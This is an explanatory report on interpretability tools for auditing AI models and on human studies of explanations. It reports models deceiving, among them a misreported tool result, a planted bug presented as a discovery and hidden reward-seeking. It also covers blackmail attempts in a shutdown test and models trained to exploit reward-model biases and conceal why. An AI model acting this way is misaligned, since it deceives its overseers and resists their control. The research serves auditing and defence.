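An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on the summaries also gave the descriptions their style, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduced unknown biases.

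An auditor of the invoice agent could face a problem like one of their cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where it misreported the result, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the account of the arithmetic. It showed features for "ends in 91" while the model was still reading the question, and these affected the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph gives weaker support to the researchers' interpretation of the model's intentions, which rests mostly on where certain words appeared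 in the descriptions.

### Why accurate rebuilding does not make the text true

The training target doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Because the two copies train together, they could develop a private code in which "rabbit" means something unrelated to rabbits. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but the scores fell only slightly. The words therefore seem to carry their ordinary meanings, though the descriptions can still be false.

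False claims can remain in a description because they barely lower the reconstruction score. For example, a description might say that a passage concerns Korean history and mentions a particular king. If the reconstructor uses the topic but not the king, an invented king doesn't lower the score. The researchers tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

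The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can make up plausible details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. For a couplet about a carrot, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such inventions was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Statements about general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

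These findings concern claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. Auditors most want to verify claims like "the agent suspects a duplicate", but they have no text to check these against. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and then confirming those themes by other means.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, doesn't need a second model to write a description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how it calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activation alter the model's final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, *J*. The reading for an activation *h* is then

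softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer's output into a score for each token, and "softmax" converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

The lens averages across prompts because an activation can lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. It is meant to find concepts that the model is generally disposed to put into words.

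In the best-known example, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readings from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

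They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

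The lens takes much less compute than a natural language autoencoder, which writes about 500 tokens for every activation and becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. But its output is cruder, with no single entry for "prompt injection", so a reader must notice "prompt" and "injection" separately. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate. If it contained "supplier", "duplicate" and "manager", the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had represented the supplier or the manager as the source of the duplicate. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable, as are some from later layers.

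### Reading an activation and changing it

A concept that the lens reads from a model's activations may play no part in the model's decision. The lens's developers showed this by giving a model several tasks involving Spanish passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model now called the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

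The same reading therefore corresponded to a cause of the model's output in some tasks but not in others, and only the exchange showed the difference. The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, no numbers appeared in the lens, yet the model broke the lines in about the right places, so it was using the length in some form that the lens did not pick up. An auditor who finds no mention of nationality in the readings can't conclude that nationality had no effect on the output.

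Researchers can also use natural language autoencoders to intervene on a model. They edit a description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's real activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet in which Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the description's rabbits to mice, its carrots to cheese and its "habit" to "house". The new rhyme appeared only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The edit could also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned its rhyme.

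Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became much more common. A random change to the activation had less effect. Since the edit did not name the numbers the model should give, this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the behaviour varied with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

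Interventions can also mislead, because they may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. The auditor of the invoice agent should therefore include a control. If "duplicate" appears in the lens just before a cancellation, she could replace it with "new" in 20 runs and make a random change of the same size in 20 others. If the agent stops cancelling only in the runs where "duplicate" was replaced, that concept probably contributed to the decision.

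### Signs that a model recognises a test

To look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put in writing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

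Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions. The rate was below 1% in conversations from real users who had agreed to the use of their data.

No one can check these figures against what the model actually recognised, so the researchers tested whether the figures moved in the expected direction. Pushing the activations towards the idea of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing them away from that idea lowered the rate. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for every one, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

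This is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages have no natural meaning. With 50 chances to flag each transcript, a false alarm in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It also missed cases in a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, where it found less awareness than the model had openly written down, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The researchers advise using the percentages to compare tests.

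Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. Researchers used the Jacobian lens to examine this in a similar blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5. In the test, an executive plans to shut the model down, and the model learns from his emails that he is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output while the model was still reading. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

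The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. But a report that gave only the original result (no blackmail in 180 runs) would make the model look safer than this experiment suggests.

### Tests with a planted objective

Researchers can test whether these methods detect hidden faults by planting one in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, the study found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases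 and hide the reason.

Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it. The result supports giving auditors more access, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it doesn't show how much the activations contributed. Anthropic says that in earlier experiments the interpretability tools helped by leading auditors to the incriminating training data.

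Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an automated auditor, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, and varied its tools. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the model's odd habits; its report had to establish that the model had learned that these habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to any training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

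The autoencoder still helped when the auditor had all the training data, but it added nothing when the auditor had only the early training data, which included the invented documents. In that case, the auditor usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The autoencoder also did not help the auditor discover significantly more of the individual habits. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit, such as adding chocolate, to the reason behind it.

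There are several reasons to be cautious about the 12% to 15%:

- The researchers applied the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- They changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had a reason, since the older scheme had undervalued such evidence, but the change favours tools that provide it.
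- The verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had absorbed the invented documents too. When it named the Oxford study, it may have drawn partly on its own memory and not only on the activation. This would still help an auditor find the fault, but it would make the description less faithful as an account of that activation.

The Jacobian lens did well on a model with the same planted objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its readings even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the objective. The logit lens, an older technique that omits the correction for differences between layers, found neither word in the model with the objective.

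In another test, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" when a model trained to cheat on coding tasks began answering ordinary coding requests. Much of this signal was already present after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before it was trained to cheat, so the words may partly reflect those documents. In both tests, the researchers also counted words they had reason to expect, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which words to count.

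### The case against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised a more basic doubt in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Detectors built from SAE features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. The team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, though it did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

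The main reply is that the comparison favours probes. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE might reveal one nobody suspected. A probe can also detect information the model contains but doesn't use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

But SAEs did not reliably help in the automated audit, where the task was to find unsuspected concepts. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained these SAEs on general text. In an earlier version of the audit by Bricken and colleagues, SAEs did help when their training data included the invented documents. This suggests that SAEs are more useful to a developer who can train them on the right data than to an outside auditor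 who cannot.

Outsiders have also had little opportunity to test the newer methods on the models that matter most. Most of the results above come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained autoencoders for open models, and they note that another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a similar method. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. Anthropic also invited outside comments on the lens. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports those of two neuroscientists, which mostly concern consciousness and don't help an auditor estimate how often a reading is wrong.

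### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault is probably easier to find than a natural one. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents that described its objective in plain English, so it had words for that objective. A fault that arises by accident may have no such description in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that starts only on a particular cue). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads, as the line breaks did.

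The best evidence that the methods can find natural faults comes from a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the word "vodka" in the prompt seemed not to be the cause of the Russian answer. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned another.

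The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the explanation independently of the activations. Nobody had planted this fault. But the researchers could already see that something was wrong, because the answers were in Russian, and finding the cause of a visible fault is easier than discovering one that does not show in the model's behaviour.

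In a similar case from the lens, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readings as the model changed course, and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before it had written anything about deception. Such examples were hand-picked and the misconduct was visible in the transcripts, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often the same words appear in runs without misconduct.

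Nobody knows, then, how often an audit would detect a hidden fault that arose naturally. Even if it did so as often as for the planted fault, a clean result would be weak evidence that the model has no such fault. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's model has a hidden objective. She runs one automated audit that would detect the objective 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.8% (0.10 × 0.87 divided by 0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90).

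## Studies of people who read explanations

Even a faithful explanation does harm if readers misunderstand it or trust the system too much because of it. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people, and the results depend on what they measured. Some researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do with a new input. Others test whether it helps people notice the model's errors or make better decisions with its advice. The refused applicant instead needs help contesting a decision. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, bank staff who have learned to predict a model's scores may still accept a score that is badly wrong.

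### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than 50,000 dollars. The students first studied examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers chose cases so that students could not do well just by working out the true answer, and had to predict the model's mistakes too.

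Two of the paper's 20 main comparisons stood out. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). Explanations that compared a case with a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points (interval 1 to 18) when students had to predict the output for an edited input. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so neither result is secure.

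The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with the edited inputs. They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods, even though the combination did not clearly improve their predictions.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people predicted a model's output less accurately as the number of calculation steps increased. This supports Rudin's preference for small models, at least for readers who need to work out a score themselves.

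### Noticing the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model are also good at catching its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added up points for each feature. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every version, apart from one unusual apartment, so almost any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

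In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its formula predicted the model's price estimates much better than the others did, by about 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the paper's test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although following it would have improved their own estimates.

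The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. This happened in three of the four experiments, with differences of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

The exception was an experiment in which participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model. In the last experiment, the researchers added a message to some screens saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw this message, the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual apartment.

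Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a dataset with six planted problems, a trained model and an explanation tool. The tool was either the SHAP software or one that displayed a readable model as a set of curves. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of suspicion. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which caused a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four people questioned it. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

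The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled explanations that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably. More experienced data scientists were somewhat less likely to accept the scrambled explanations. People who saw the readable model's curves answered factual questions about them more accurately than people who saw SHAP's charts.

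### Making better decisions

The most recent evidence suggests that AI advice often helps people, but that explaining the advice adds little. Haag (2026) combined the results of experiments with 4,589 participants. People who got advice with explanations performed better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who got advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small benefit may be an overestimate.

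Studies of clinicians show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the features of the explanation.

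A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, according to the abstract reposted by the Living Library, a governance research website. In such cases, a person overseeing the system may be correcting some of its errors but overruling more of its good answers.

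Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed a fairer test of what explanations add. In eight earlier studies where explanations had helped, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, people alone recognised 51% of fake hotel reviews, people with AI help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In another, on loan defaults, people using the model closed about two thirds of the gap between their unaided performance and the model's. These studies couldn't show whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, because the best strategy would have been to accept all its answers.

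The researchers therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some got the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and others also got an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a researcher wrote them by hand.

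This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

There is less evidence on written explanations from language models. A company blog post, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, describes an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which evaluators decided which proposals to reject. A language model's bare recommendation brought their decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding a written rationale did not. This fits the earlier results, but the account is second-hand and deserves little weight until someone checks it against the original paper.

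### Why explanations increase agreement with wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one should have rejected it. Explanations can cause this because most present only the evidence for the system's answer. Suppose a beer review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI labels it positive. If the AI highlights only the praise, a busy reader may never reach the complaint. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the model, they still draw attention away from evidence that the label is wrong.

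People can also treat the existence of an explanation as evidence of quality. Some data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available, though they admitted they did not fully understand its numbers. They also made up stories to account for strange results. A model can be wrong for reasons that sound sensible, so a reader who checks only whether the reasons make sense will accept many of its errors. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations create.

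Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a bank employee reviews 100 of a model's recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, 80 of which are right. Without explanations, she follows 85% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so she makes 68 + 12 = 80 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so she makes 72 + 8 = 80. Her accuracy is unchanged, but she now accepts 12 of the model's errors instead of 8.

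If the model is more accurate, the same change in her behaviour looks like an improvement:

| Right recommendations out of 100 | Her correct decisions without explanations | Her correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 95 | 84 | 88 |

In the second row, she is worse at spotting errors than before, but she scores four points higher because there are so few errors to spot. A study that reports only this gain would mislead the bank about how well she supervises the model. If her job is to catch rare and costly mistakes, the bank needs to know how many wrong recommendations she accepted.

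Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance on the AI by showing people the evidence for its second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Where explanations helped

In many of the studies with positive results, the AI was much better at the task than the people were, so anything that persuaded them to accept its answers raised their scores. This helps if the aim is to get hesitant staff to use a good system, but a bank could achieve the same thing more cheaply by publishing the model's accuracy.

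Other successes depended more on people understanding the model. LIME helped students predict a model's output for income records, which have a few named inputs, but did not clearly help with film reviews. The two-feature formula helped people predict the model's estimates of apartment prices because they could do the sum themselves. Both explanations were short enough to apply to a new case.

Explanations also helped when readers had an independent way to recognise a mistake. On the book reviews, people who saw highlighted words were about 5% *more* accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw several obvious errors learned to rely on the AI less. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI support for judging tutors' feedback, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an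 AI was unreliable. It also notes that people are more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflict.

The evidence on doctors is mixed. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their performance fell substantially when the advice was wrong. Explanations may therefore help doctors judge how reliable a system is overall without helping them identify its individual errors.

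### Contesting a decision

In the experiments above, people received advice and then made a decision. The refused loan applicant faces a decision the bank has already made, and she wants to know whether she has grounds to object. No published trial seems to have given real loan applicants different explanations and measured whether they could challenge a refusal. This is a serious gap, since European and American law entitle people to reasons partly so that they can find mistakes and object.

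The closest evidence comes from studies of how well lay readers understand explanations. One study, described in the review of medical imaging, randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual explanations, LIME or another attribution method. Those given counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This gives some support to sending counterfactuals to credit applicants, but the study used questionnaires about images, so it doesn't show that an applicant could find an error in her own credit record. Greater satisfaction with the explanation could even discourage her from objecting to a mistaken refusal.

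A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give volunteers a fictional financial history and a refusal letter from a bank whose records include a late payment that never happened. Half the letters would give only reasons, and half would also give a counterfactual. The researchers would count how many people found the false late payment, asked for a correction and contacted the right office. They should also include cases with no error, because a letter that makes everyone complain isn't helping people recognise a mistake.

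### Designing a report and testing it on its readers

These results favour separate versions for different readers, each with no more detail than its reader can use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight features with the formula did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state who their work is for and which decisions it is meant to support. For the bank, this could mean a one-page letter for the applicant, a short screen for staff, and a version for the auditor with the full formula and test results.

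The staff screen should show the model's confidence, which worked as well as explanations in the experiments on reviews and logic questions. That confidence has to be accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence percentages for the reviews before using them, because the percentages did not match how often the AI was right. The screen should also warn staff about unusual applications, such as the retired farmer with large savings and no salary.

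A report should also include examples of errors, with the explanations the system gave for them, to show readers that a wrong decision can come with a sensible reason. The experimental support for this is indirect, since it comes from people who saw errors as they worked rather than in a report. Examples of errors could also make readers trust the system too little. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that trust in automated systems tends to fall quickly after errors and is hard to restore. The report should therefore print the error rate beside the examples, so that a few striking failures don't persuade readers that the system usually fails.

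The order in which people read things also matters. Staff could record their own view of an application before seeing the model's, as in the experiment where the formula did no harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends combining independent human and AI judgements. It reanalysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people under 16 kinds of explained advice. Combining independent judgements was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons and less accurate in three, all of which involved fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone barely beat chance. Some of the data came from Bansal and colleagues, so this evidence is not entirely separate from theirs.

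No design rule here is reliable enough to replace a test on actual readers. Many studies in medicine ask people whether they think a tool would help them, as examples in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) show, but the students' ratings suggest that the answers mean little. It is better to give readers a task:

| Reader | Task | What to count |
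|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Read a refusal letter based on a record that may contain an error | Errors found, and objections to correct records |
| Bank employee | Decide on applications, some of which the model scored wrongly | Wrong scores accepted and right scores rejected, separately |
| Manager of the invoice agent | Read transcripts with the agent's explanations | Unrequested cancellations noticed |
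| Auditor | Predict the model's output for new cases | Correct predictions |

In each test, a comparison group should get the same material without the explanations, so that the organisation can tell whether the explanations helped or the task was easy. Another group could get deliberately false explanations, as in the survey of data scientists. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers shuffled the reasons behind an AI's recommended doses without telling the doctors. If readers do equally well with shuffled reasons, they aren't using the content of the real ones.

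Such tests need more people than an organisation might expect. If 60% of staff notice a wrong score without an explanation and 40% notice it with one, a test that shows each person one wrong score needs about 97 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with ten people per group would probably miss the harm. Showing each person several wrong scores reduces the number of people needed.

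### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. People judging beer reviews spent 13 minutes on the task and earned $3.35 on average. A loan officer has a manager, a queue of applications and perhaps a legal duty to the applicant. These pressures could make her more careful than the participants or more willing to accept the model's answer, and we can't tell which from these experiments. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of this research, argues that the field largely overlooks realistic decisions.

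The sessions are also short. People spent 16 minutes on average on the logic questions, and the data scientists spent about 44 minutes on their survey. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations may teach people which facts matter for a task, so they might help more over months. Staff might also stop reading them in that time.

Even when experiments give people feedback, it differs from the feedback they would get in real work. The people judging book reviews learned after each answer whether they had been right, whereas a bank finds out years later whether a borrower repaid, and usually never finds out whether someone it refused would have. Learning from obvious errors may have protected the people judging reviews, but bank staff have little chance to learn this way.

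Errors were also common in these tests, because researchers need enough of them to measure. The AI was wrong about 16% of the reviews and 35% of the logic questions. If the invoice agent takes an unrequested action in 1% of its runs, only about one in every 100 explanations a manager reads will accompany such an action. Someone who caught most of the errors in a half-hour test may no longer be looking for them when they are that rare.

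## Published reports examined case by case

The same questions apply to any published report: which examples it contains, how the developer chose them, which explanations it gives, how anyone checked those explanations, and who outside the company could repeat the checks. The answers are very different for three documents from 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, includes an analysis of the model's activations. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

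| | OpenAI's classifier card | White-box part of the Opus 4.8 card | Anthropic's incident assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No images, because possessing them is a crime | Rates of internal signals in training runs | One complete transcript, and excerpts from the others |
| Selection | Images from past cases, users' uploads, partners' own images | A sample of training runs, and some of the tokens in each | A search of about 481 million transcripts |
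| Explanations | A risk score for each image | Descriptions of activations | A cause for each incident |
| Checks | Results by group, and tests by partners | Comparison with meaningless changes to the activations | Repeated runs with altered evidence |
| Who can verify | Vetted organisations that use the classifier | Few people outside Anthropic | Anyone, for one transcript; METR, for the rest |

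### A classifier whose inputs nobody may print

Websites can find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of images investigators have already verified. OpenAI's classifier is for images without a known fingerprint. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the classifier gives human reviewers a risk score and a separate signal that an image may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that receives reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past cases.

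OpenAI can't print example images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries and every viewing harms the child again. The card therefore relies on statistics and descriptions. The sections OpenAI lists cover the make-up of the data, performance by demographic group, tests by partners, the choice of the final version and known limitations. None explains individual flags. If the classifier flags someone's lawful photograph, they might learn from the card how often this happens, but not why it happened to them.

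The most important figures are the detection rates for separate groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, but 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups, so it missed the former at 2.5 to 4 times the rate. They add that images of abused Black children may be more likely to go undetected, if the test images resemble real ones. The tags are a weak point because they are estimates of race, and American racial categories don't measure how people look.

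OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images, find about as many abusive ones, and be right about twice as often when it flagged an image. These estimates are consistent with each other, but they don't show how accurate either tool is. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, including the same number of abusive images, so the share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%. If 400 of the 1,000 had been abusive, the share would rise from 40% to 77%. Reviewers using the new tool would see mostly false alarms in the first case and mostly abusive images in the second. The comparison also can't reveal abusive images that both tools missed if reviewers checked only images that at least one tool had flagged.

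Three companies tested the classifier before its release. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, and invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first two figures measure different things, since 72% is a share of the most confident flags and 90% is a share of one kind of abusive case. The ban rate also depends on the company's rules, so it is hard to read as a measure of accuracy.

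Outside experts welcomed the card mainly because nobody else in the field had published one. Some of them had asked for such cards in April, in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), arguing that no one could say how well these systems worked and that organisations often gave up on tools because they couldn't evaluate them. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the new figures can help organisations decide how high a score should trigger a human review, help developers see what to improve, and help the field begin to agree on common measures. The outside experts include Margaret Mitchell, who led the paper that proposed model cards, so they are hardly neutral about the format. But they used the card to criticise the product, which is some evidence that it was informative.

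OpenAI took a risk by publishing the low figure for Black children. Its competitors may have the same problem or a worse one, but they publish nothing comparable, so readers can't tell. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism and legal liability is a major obstacle to such disclosures. If readers punished the only company that reports a gap, they would give the others a reason to stay silent.

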